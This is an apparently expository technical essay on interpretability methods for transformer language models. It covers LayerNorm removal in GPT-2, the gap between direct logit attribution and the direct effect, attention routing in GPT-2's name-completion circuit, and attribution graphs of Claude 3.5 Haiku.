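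The average covers all positions, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation just before the final normalisation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma$ over the current batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text markers. The penalty trains the model to give all its final vectors similar lengths, so that one constant can be used for all of them.

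### The cost in loss

Fine-tuning alone changes a model, so Baroni and colleagues also trained a control of each size for the same number of steps, with its normalisations intact. The table gives the average loss in nats per token on a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of text and code.

| Model | Original | Control | Constant scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
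| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The converted models are worse than the originals by 0.03 to 0.10 nats, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the controls. Heimersheim used scaling laws to estimate that a similar loss of 0.05 nats is roughly equivalent to shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 to 93 million parameters.

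On the unfiltered Pile, the converted GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130.2, against 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three sequences out of 10,000: a court opinion and two pieces of program code. In each, the problem began at a control character or line break in a combination that the fine-tuning text lacked, and the loss on some later tokens reached millions of nats. Losses that large could explain the average, which amounts to 1.3 billion nats over 10.2 million tokens, or roughly 400,000 for each token in three sequences of about a thousand.

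The original GPT-2 XL cannot make errors this large because its final normalisation scales every vector to the same length before applying the gain, which limits the gap between any two logits. With a constant scale there is no such limit, so an unusually long vector produces correspondingly extreme logits.

The filtered Pile excludes every sequence containing a token that never occurs in the fine-tuning text. The most common such token is the tab, so the filter removes a good deal of ordinary code as well as stray control characters. The losses in the table are therefore for text that resembles the fine-tuning data. Most of the interpretability tests used the same filtered set.

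### How far DLA is from the direct effect

Baroni and colleagues computed both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The output of interest was the logit of the correct next token. They summarised the discrepancy as

$$\text{error}=\frac{\sum_i|\text{DLA}_i-\text{DE}_i|}{\sum_i|\text{DE}_i|}\times100\% .$$

| Model | Error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
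| Original | 49.07% | 29.92 to 66.10 |
| Control | 57.85% | 38.52 to 74.52 |
| Constant scale | 0.00% | 0.00 to 0.00 |

The zero follows from the algebra, so it is mainly a check on the code. The 49 percent is more informative. An average over half a million tokens should have a much narrower interval, so the interval probably reflects differences between heads. The control shows that fine-tuning without replacing the normalisation doesn't improve DLA. Its figure is higher, but the two intervals overlap too heavily to conclude that fine-tuning makes DLA worse.

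An error of 49 percent gives the size of DLA's discrepancy but not its direction, so DLA may overstate some heads' effects and understate others'. Suppose two heads each have a direct effect of 1. DLA values of 1.5 and 1.5 give an error of 50 percent, as do values of 1.5 and 0.5. The first pair exaggerates both heads equally and preserves their ranking, while the second makes one head look three times as important as the other. Baroni and colleagues report seeing no consistent proportion between the size of the discrepancy and the size of the effect, so multiplying DLA by a fixed factor would not correct it.

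The figure also concerns single logits, and the error for a difference between logits could be very different. If we ignore LayerNorm's constant bias, DLA leaves out the relative change in scale multiplied by the output that would remain without the component. Suppose that, without some head, the correct token would have a logit of −100 and its nearest rival −102, and that removing the head shrinks the scale by 1 percent. DLA is then off by about 1 for each logit, but by only 0.02 for their difference. If a model's logits share a large offset, a test on single logits will mostly measure how the scale acts on that offset, which doesn't affect the prediction. Baroni and colleagues don't report the error for logit differences, so their 49 percent is a poor guide for studies that use them.

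The test covered attention heads in one small model but not MLPs, although the neurons that act mainly through the scale are in the last MLP. It also compared DLA only with effects on the last residual vector, so it left out whatever a head does through later heads and MLPs, even in the converted model. In a post about the work, Baroni and colleagues say that perfect linear attribution doesn't solve every problem in interpretability.

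### Attribution patching did not improve

Normalisation was also one of the main suspected causes of errors in attribution patching. It makes the gradient along a vector's own direction zero, even though a large patch may have a large effect.

Baroni and colleagues tested this suspicion on GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They patched the whole residual stream at one position before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions and subtracted the converted model's total from the control's, so a positive difference would mean that the constant scale had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

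So there was no improvement. The negative sign means little, because the average over the twelve layers is only about one standard error below zero, even treating the layers as independent. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the main source of error must be elsewhere, in the attention heads' softmax, which can saturate, and in the MLPs.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison involves two different models. The converted model's attention heads and MLPs adapted to a constant scale, and they may respond less linearly than the control's. If so, normalisation could still cause a fair part of the error in ordinary GPT-2. Patching the entire stream at a position is also about the largest change one can make there. A smaller patch, such as one head's output, keeps the softmax and the MLPs closer to their original state, and a constant scale might make more difference in that case.

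Still, linear normalisation made one of the two approximations exact but left the other about as inaccurate as before, so fixing the normalisation may not be enough to make the totals trustworthy.

### Overconfidence without the scale

Baroni and colleagues also studied the entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons. They replaced the activation of each of the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium with its average. The loss rose in the original model, rose less in the control, and did not change measurably in the converted model. This is good evidence that these neurons work through the scale, because in the converted model a search based on weights still ranks the same neurons highest, and they still write mostly into the effective null space.

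The converted GPT-2 Medium was also more confident than the original, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86. Its calibration was worse, with an expected calibration error of 0.034. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 70 percent confidence with 60 percent accuracy counts as 0.1. For the original model the paper prints 0.0019, which would imply an eighteenfold increase. But that value lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, and the intended figure is almost certainly 0.019. The original GPT-2 XL's error of 0.022 supports this reading. With the corrected figure, the calibration error rose by a factor of slightly less than two.

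The disabled neurons can account for only part of the overconfidence. Ablating all three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by a little over 3 percent, while the converted model's entropy was about 12 percent lower. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three in the control lowered its entropy to that of the converted model, but their losses still differed by 0.06 nats. Baroni and colleagues infer that something more complicated is going on.

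A likely contributor is the training loss itself. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, point out that a model with a final normalisation cannot reduce its loss $\ell$ by lengthening the last vector $h$. Without the normalisation, suppose the correct token has probability $p$ and its logit leads every other by at least $m>0$. Then

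$$\nabla_h\ell\cdot h\le-(1-p)\,m<0 ,$$

so each small training step on that token lengthens $h$ and spreads the logits further apart. In small models trained on simple stories, Kanavalau and colleagues saw logits grow rapidly once the final normalisation was gone. A penalty that pulled the length toward a fixed target largely stopped the growth.

The penalty in the GPT-2 work pulls the vectors toward the current batch's average instead of a fixed target, and that average can drift upward during training. This could explain why GPT-2 Medium became overconfident, but it fits the GPT-2 XL results less well. For GPT-2 XL, the entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.381 in the converted model and 2.358 in the control, so ordinary fine-tuning raised confidence more than fine-tuning with a constant scale did. No entropy is given for the GPT-2 Medium control, and some of the fall from 2.86 to 2.53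 may also come from fine-tuning.

GPT-2 XL's entropy neurons also differ. According to the post, the top three have about a tenth of the effect of the top three in GPT-2 Small, and they raise confidence instead of lowering it. The paper's appendix also describes a reversal, but one in which ablating these neurons makes GPT-2 XL more confident. Ablation does that in the smaller models too, so it would not be a reversal, and the post's version is probably correct.

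### Is it still GPT-2?

One objection is that explaining a converted model does not explain the original GPT-2. Heimersheim acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew whether findings would carry over, though he took some encouragement from other interpretability tools that had transferred between related models. Baroni and colleagues reply that researchers can study the converted models in their own right if their aim is to understand a capable language model, whichever one it is. They also offer the converted models as stand-ins for the originals, to be "used with caution" because the internals are similar but not identical.

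The first reply is reasonable, but their own measurements weaken the second. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, while in the converted model it stays between 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 percent, so the conversion changed attention patterns as well as scales. The entropy neurons show the problem even more clearly. Someone who examined only the weights would find these neurons in both models and could easily conclude that they do the same job, when in the converted model they do almost nothing.

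The converted model cannot replace the original for estimating what DLA omits in GPT-2, because the conversion removes the effect being measured. The 49 percent figure came from the original model.

Heimersheim argued that because GPT-2, once fine-tuned, loses little performance without a varying scale, the common practice of freezing the scale probably doesn't hide anything important. But the small loss only shows that a model can learn to manage without a varying scale. Before fine-tuning, the model does use it, as the collapse without fine-tuning shows and as Heimersheim acknowledges in a footnote. The later measurements count against his inference, at least for single logits and for confidence.

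### Newer models

There is little evidence from newer models. In their post, Baroni and colleagues say they started to convert the Pythia models but ran out of time. They have also narrowed their claim. In the July 2025 abstract, they wrote that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, in a workshop version, they wrote only that it was not essential for comparable performance. For the April 2026 ICLR version, they added "Small" to the title, making it *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. In their ICLR slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues still list as open questions whether the method works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and why the converted models are overconfident.

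The study by Kanavalau and colleagues comes closest to an independent replication. They trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch, using RMSNorm and other features of current architectures, and faded out the chosen normalisations together instead of one by one. Fading out only the normalisations inside the layers raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Fading out the final one as well raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 percent, excluding one run that went badly wrong. The models are smaller than GPT-2 Small, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model like Qwen3-8B could adapt in the same way.

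Kanavalau and colleagues prefer to keep the final normalisation because it makes training more reliable. For direct logit attribution (DLA), this is the wrong normalisation to keep, because it is the only thing that makes DLA differ from the direct effect.

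## Attention routing in GPT-2's name-completion circuit

Even with linear normalisation, DLA does not count a head's effect on where later heads attend. The best-known example of this effect is in the original GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this task, called indirect object identification, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads that is mainly responsible for the model's performance on it.

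The usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the correct name's logit was 3.56 nats higher on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3 percent of prompts.

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes two ways a model could solve the task. The model could collect both names at the last position and have an MLP delete the repeated one, or a head could attend to the name that isn't repeated and copy it. DLA can help distinguish these methods, because the large terms would belong to MLPs in the first case and to heads that attend to "Mary" in the second. GPT-2 Small uses the second method, but DLA doesn't explain why those heads skip "John".

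### Copying heads and steering heads

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) do most of the copying. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. At the final "to", these heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

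Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and four heads in layers 7 and 8 keep them from attending to "John". Wang and colleagues call these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. They attend from the final "to" mainly to the second "John", and their output changes the name movers' queries.

The steering heads get their information from heads that act at the second "John", where a repetition is easier to detect than at "to". As the TransformerLens tutorial explains, a head at "to" that gave 0.3 of its attention to each of two "John"s would produce much the same output as one that gave 0.6 to a single "John". The table shows the main chain of heads.

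| Heads | Where they write | What they influence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | Token after the first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | Second "John" | Values of the steering heads |
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | Second "John" | Values of the steering heads |
| Steering heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Final "to" | Queries of the name movers |
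| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Final "to" | Logits |

The heads in the first three rows write at earlier positions, so those outputs have no DLA term. The steering heads have DLA terms, but those terms measure only what the heads write directly toward one name or the other.

### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues found these links with a method they introduced, path patching. It is activation patching restricted to one route. Each original prompt has a partner with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. To measure how a head $h$ affects the name movers' queries, one proceeds as follows:

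1. Run the model on both prompts and record the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace $h$'s output with its output on the partner prompt. Keep every other head's output frozen, and let the MLPs and normalisations recompute. Record the queries that the name movers would now form.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only those queries replaced, and let everything after them recompute. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the path from $h$ to the queries.

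Freezing the other heads in step 2 excludes routes that pass through a third head. If the receiver is the last residual vector instead of the queries, the same procedure measures how $h$ affects the logits other than through later heads. Wang and colleagues call this a direct effect, but it can also include effects through later MLPs, which the earlier definition excludes.

Each measurement is an average over more than 200 prompt pairs. When the last residual vector was the receiver, only five heads had large effects: the three name movers, and two heads (10.7 and 11.10) that lower the logit of the name they attend to. The four steering heads stood out when the receiver was the name movers' queries, where patching each one significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" toward the first "John".

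The steering heads make a small direct contribution. After Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, the heads that pushed directly toward "Mary" included steering heads and backup heads that took over the copying. But someone who ranked heads by DLA would probably overlook the steering heads.

### How far the steering heads move the answer

Wang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all four steering heads with those from altered prompts and let the rest of the model recompute. They separately altered which name repeats (the name signal) and where it first occurs (the position signal). The table gives the average logit difference in nats.

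| Name signal | Position signal intact | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", a swing of 6.71 nats. The name movers now attended to the first "John" and copied it. A DLA of each run would show the name movers' terms changing sign, and would credit the swing mainly to them even though the intervention changed only the steering heads. (This is a total effect, so it also includes whatever the steering heads write toward the logits themselves.)

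The position signal matters more, and it helps explain why the steering heads' DLA is small. It seems to encode how far back the first "John" is from the second. Adding text before the names while keeping that distance the same left the logit difference at 3.57. The same distance could occur with either name, so there is no particular reason for a vector that encodes it to lie along the difference between the "Mary" and "John" rows of the output matrix. The signal can still determine the answer by steering the name movers' attention away from the first "John".

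The signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues patched these heads with outputs from prompts where the position differed, which produced at least 88 percent of the drop in logit difference they saw when patching the steering heads. Outputs from prompts with a different name at the same position produced less than 8 percent of that drop.

Prompts designed to confuse the circuit give further support. When an extra sentence repeated "Mary", the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with only 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

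The list of links is less complete than the list of heads. The circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference when all heads outside it were replaced by averages. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* describes a stricter follow-up test, which kept the circuit's heads only in the roles the diagram gives them, separated by query, key, value and position, but left the MLPs alone. The average logit difference was then 1.85, about half the original, with a standard deviation of 2.13. So the diagram probably omits a good deal of the routing. The roles may also be specific to this task, since heads can behave quite differently on broad text than on one dataset, according to a Transformer Circuits Thread post about viewing attention heads.

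### Why routing breaks the sum

Consider one head at the last position $t$. Its score for position $j$ is

$$s_j=\frac{(W_Qx_t)\cdot(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and the key. The attention weights are $A_j=e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$. Let $v_j$ be what the head would add to the logit difference if it attended only to position $j$, with the final scale frozen. The head's DLA is then

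$$H=\sum_j A_jv_j .$$

With the attention weights frozen, one can divide $H$ exactly among the components that wrote the vectors $x_j$ (the value path). But components also affect $H$ by changing the attention scores, and that effect doesn't divide as neatly, for two reasons.

The first is that a score is a product. If $x_t=\sum_c c$ and $x_j=\sum_{c'}c'$, then

$$s_j=\frac1{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_c\sum_{c'}(W_Qc)\cdot(W_Kc') ,$$

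so each term belongs to a pair of components, one on the query side and one on the key side. (Work on attribution graphs applies the same split to pairs of learned features.) Suppose that one such pair contributes 2 to a score. Removing either component takes away the whole 2, so the two separate effects add up to 4.

The second is the softmax. Raising one score by a small amount changes the head's output at the rate

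$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(v_j-H).$$

The effect therefore depends on how much attention position $j$ already gets and on how its value differs from the head's current output. If every position had the same value, moving attention between them would not change that output.

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the head can attend to two positions, which contribute +2 and −2 logits. If $\Delta$ is the first position's attention score minus the second's, the head's output is $H=2\tanh(\Delta/2)$. Two steering components each add 2 to $\Delta$.

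| Steering components present | $\Delta$ | Weight on first position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 0.88 | 1.52 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 | 1.93 |

Adding either component alone raises the output from 0 to 1.52. These two effects sum to 3.05, but adding both components raises the output to only 1.93, because with one present the head already attends mostly to the first position. Removing the components one at a time underestimates their joint effect instead: with both present, removing either one lowers the output by 0.40, and the two reductions sum to 0.81, less than half of 1.93. A gradient taken with both present is even less accurate, predicting that removing both would lower the output by only 0.28.

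DLA assigns the whole 1.93 to the head and nothing to the steering components, apart from anything they write to the logits directly.

Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum, 2.31 for the position signal plus 0.99 for the name signal, each with a sign, fits their table of altered signals to within 7 percent of the original logit difference on average. This is only weak evidence that the softmax hardly matters here, because inverting signals can hide its effect. In the invented example, an inverted component subtracts 2 from $\Delta$ instead of adding 2. Inverting either component lowers the output from 1.93 to 0, and inverting both lowers it to −1.93, exactly twice as far. The curve is symmetric, so these two changes would add up however saturated the softmax was.

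The row with a random name is a better test. Losing the name signal caused a drop of 1.10 nats when the position signal was intact and 0.97 when it was inverted. If the name movers had been nearly saturated, the drop should have been much smaller in the first case. The two signals therefore seem roughly additive in GPT-2 Small, which fits with the name movers giving "Mary" only 0.59 of their attention. A head that gave its target 0.98 would be more like the invented example.

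### Passing credit back through queries, keys and values

Path patching takes separate runs for every route tested, so recent methods are designed to recover the same links from one ordinary run. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) propose UNPACK, which starts from the DLA terms and passes them backward. It divides a head's term among the positions that the head reads. In their preferred version, it then splits each position's share equally among the query, key and value. Within each part, earlier components receive credit in proportion to their contribution to the attention score or the copied content. UNPACK treats MLPs similarly, neuron by neuron, and continues until all remaining credit reaches the token embeddings.

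They tested it on 100 name-completion prompts in GPT-2 Small. To check the known links, they started from the output of a head in the circuit rather than from the logits, and ranked the earlier heads by the credit each received through the expected route. The last column shows how often the expected kind of head appeared among the top 100 earlier components.

| Link | Route | Median rank | Found |
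|---|---|---|---|
| Steering heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to steering heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to steering heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

They also measured how much credit for "John" each mention of the name received. The first mention received 22.2 percent and the second only 7.3 percent. In control prompts where no name repeated, the name in the second mention's place received 23.9 percent of the credit for its own logit. UNPACK therefore shows that the second "John" works against its own logit, which DLA cannot show. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but those models had no known circuit to compare with.

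In every test, UNPACK found duplicate-token heads among the heads that feed the induction heads' queries, with a median rank of 1. This conflicts with the earlier work of Wang and colleagues, who used path patching to look for heads that influence those queries and found no significant effect. Both results could be correct if the duplicate-token heads write something into the query that makes up much of the score but stays nearly the same when the names change. Even so, a high rank in UNPACK doesn't establish that the link matters for the answer.

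Part of the reason is that UNPACK never recomputes anything. It uses the observed normalisation scales and drops bias terms. It holds the query at its observed value when dividing a score among the key's components, and holds the key at its observed value when dividing the score among the query's. It splits credit equally between query, key and value by convention rather than by measurement. UNPACK also divides up one position's score without comparing it with the scores of other positions. A component that raised every score by 2 would therefore receive the same credit as one that raised only that score by 2, although adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

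When contributions partly cancel, their shares of the total can become very large, and these shares multiply at each step backward. If two components contribute +3 and −2 to a score, their exact shares are 300 and −200 percent. UNPACK limits this by dividing each contribution by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which here is 4 instead of the net score of 1. The shares become 75 and −50 percent, so three quarters of the credit is lost. In a test on ten prompts without this floor, where the method should conserve credit, "Mary" received more credit than the second "John" in only half the prompts, and the gap between the two mentions of "John" had the wrong sign. A floor of 0.1 was enough to correct the sign, so the method recovers the expected pattern only when it does not conserve the total credit exactly.

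Chen and colleagues checked their basic scores in the Pythia models by subtracting a component's output from the inputs of later attention layers and measuring how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Among components in the same layer, the scores' rank correlation with this damage averaged between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the model. This is decent evidence that the scores find components that matter to later attention, but the check covered single steps, not the long paths that UNPACK builds from them.

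### Tracing what a query and a key have in common

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, ask a narrower question: what made a given head attend to a given position? Their method, ACC++, combines the query and key matrices into one matrix and takes its singular value decomposition:

$$W_Q^\top W_K=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top .$$

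Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ on the query side with a direction $v_k$ on the key side. The score is high when the two positions' vectors match along these pairs. ACC++ splits each earlier component's output along these directions and treats each piece as a candidate signal.

If candidate $i$ adds $C_{ij}$ to the score of position $j$, its importance for the attention given to position $m$ is

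$$I_i=\int_0^1 p_m(r)\Bigl(C_{im}-\sum_jC_{ij}\,p_j(r)\Bigr)dr ,$$

where $p(r)$ is the attention pattern with all scores multiplied by $r$. The integral follows the pattern from uniform attention at $r=0$ to the observed weights at $r=1$. This accounts for both features of the softmax that UNPACK neglects. A candidate that raises all scores equally gets zero, and in the invented example each steering component gets 0.24, half of the rise in attention from 0.50 to 0.98.

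ACC++ then removes the candidates from the score in order of importance, recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For the name task, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of positions available to attend to, or about 0.17 at the fifteenth token. ACC++ treats the removed candidates as the explanation for the attention weight, then repeats the search on the heads that supplied them, building a circuit for a single prompt.

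In GPT-2 Small, the average circuit for this task had 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method that used a linear substitute for the softmax. In the newer, larger Gemma-2 2B, the number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used only one direction. Removing or strengthening some of these signals substantially changed the models' performance on the task, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects.

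The circuits also differ between prompts, which averaging hides. In GPT-2 Small they form two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause. Name mover 9.9 belongs to both, but the signals in its query point in partly opposite directions between the groups. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and steering head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the final "to". When the correct name comes first, name mover 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

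Wang and colleagues didn't study the name movers' keys, because the correct name appears so early that they expected its key to hold little information about the task. Franco and colleagues found that the key carries a useful signal, at least when the correct name comes second. The verbal descriptions of the signals are less certain. One language model wrote them and another judged them, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B had a description that passed a statistical test.

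ACC++ recomputes the softmax but still freezes much of the computation. It examines the query with the keys frozen, and the keys with the query frozen, so it cannot measure how much of a score depends on changing both together. Its scores are sums of contributions from the original run, so removing one does not change the normalisation before the head. It calculates the importance of each candidate once and doesn't update it as removals change the softmax. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a lower one gives a larger circuit. When an MLP supplies a signal, ACC++ does not trace what caused the MLP to produce it.

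ACC++ also explains attention weights rather than logits. It can identify what made a name mover attend to "Mary", but measuring how many of the 3.56 nats depend on it still requires an intervention.

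## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with attention held fixed

Wang and colleagues needed many hand-designed patching runs to map one task in GPT-2 Small. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that computes a comparable diagram, called an attribution graph, for a single prompt in a much larger model. They developed it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from 2024. Like DLA, the method writes each quantity it explains as an exact sum, which it achieves by freezing attention patterns and normalisation scales. It would therefore have missed the main effect of the steering heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit. A second paper, published in July 2025, tried to address this omission.

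### Features in place of neurons

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram made of neurons is hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues used learned features instead. A feature is a unit that is active on only a small fraction of tokens and, ideally, responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". They learned the features by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

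$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the prediction of the true MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The training loss is the squared prediction error plus a penalty for active features.

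The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7 percent.

Ameisen and colleagues first tested the transcoder by replacing all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with its predictions and running the result from start to finish. The most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50 percent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens, could be quite different. Attention ran as usual in this test, so an error in predicting an early MLP's output could change where later heads attended as well as what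 they copied.

### A graph for one prompt

To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the transcoder's error, $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$, as a constant at every layer and position, and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly, but only because the error terms make up for whatever the features miss, so Ameisen and colleagues say the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

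The graph's nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. The edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} r_t^\top J_\ell\,d_s^{\ell},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^\ell$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the vector with which the target reads the stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries a change in the stream from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. It is a sum over every path made of residual connections and frozen heads, and each step through a head multiplies by $A_{t,j}W_OW_V$, the observed attention weight times the head's copying matrix. Paths through other features don't count toward the edge, since they appear in the graph as separate steps.

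The edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU, and the edges into a logit add up to that logit. An edge from a feature to a logit includes what later heads copied from the feature, which direct logit attribution (DLA) omits, but it leaves out any effect the feature had on where those heads attended.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In an extreme case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

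Ameisen and colleagues froze attention to make the interactions between features linear, so that one feature's contribution to another is well defined. Freezing also divides the work into two steps, first explaining the output given the attention patterns and then explaining the patterns. Elhage and colleagues had used the same division for small models, but Ameisen and colleagues completed only the first step. They chose case studies in which they thought attention was not the crucial part, and they say that in many other cases leaving out the second step made their graphs "essentially useless".

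The graphs can be informative when the MLPs do most of the computation. For "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The 8 matches the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the 9 twice, but suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas using the 6 twice would give 92.

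Freezing attention may have affected even one of their successful examples. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and its graph has a path for each of the three letters. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

### What the completeness scores count

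Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. To compute them, one takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another over paths of any length is an entry of

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that start at features or embeddings instead of errors, weighted toward nodes with more influence on the logits. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logits that traces back to the token embeddings. The table shows both scores for the 18-layer model on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

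| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores differ much more because losses multiply along a path. If every node gets 80 percent of its input from features and embeddings, a two-step path retains 64 percent of the influence and a four-step path 41 percent. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

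Shorter paths aren't always more accurate, however. In the separate transcoders' graph for that prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these steps, so if the original model also reinforces these features layer by layer, the shorter graph leaves that out.

Pruning lowers the scores further. On a similar acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph pruned to 236 nodes and 0.70 for one pruned to 55 nodes at the default setting.

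Neither score measures the influence that freezing removes. Errors enter the graph only where the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP output, so with a perfect transcoder both scores would be 1 even if the answer depended entirely on where the heads attended. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the replacement score as a measure of how well a transcoder reconstructs MLP outputs, and uses separate measures, such as top-token match, for how well the replaced model works as a whole.

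### Perturbations work best over short distances

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the predicted ones. In one test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence computed from the graph was 0.72. A feature's influence over all paths predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the logit did.

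A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of at least $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so most of the error probably came from differences in direction rather than size. Over more layers, the agreement in direction gradually declined, and the sizes could become very inaccurate.

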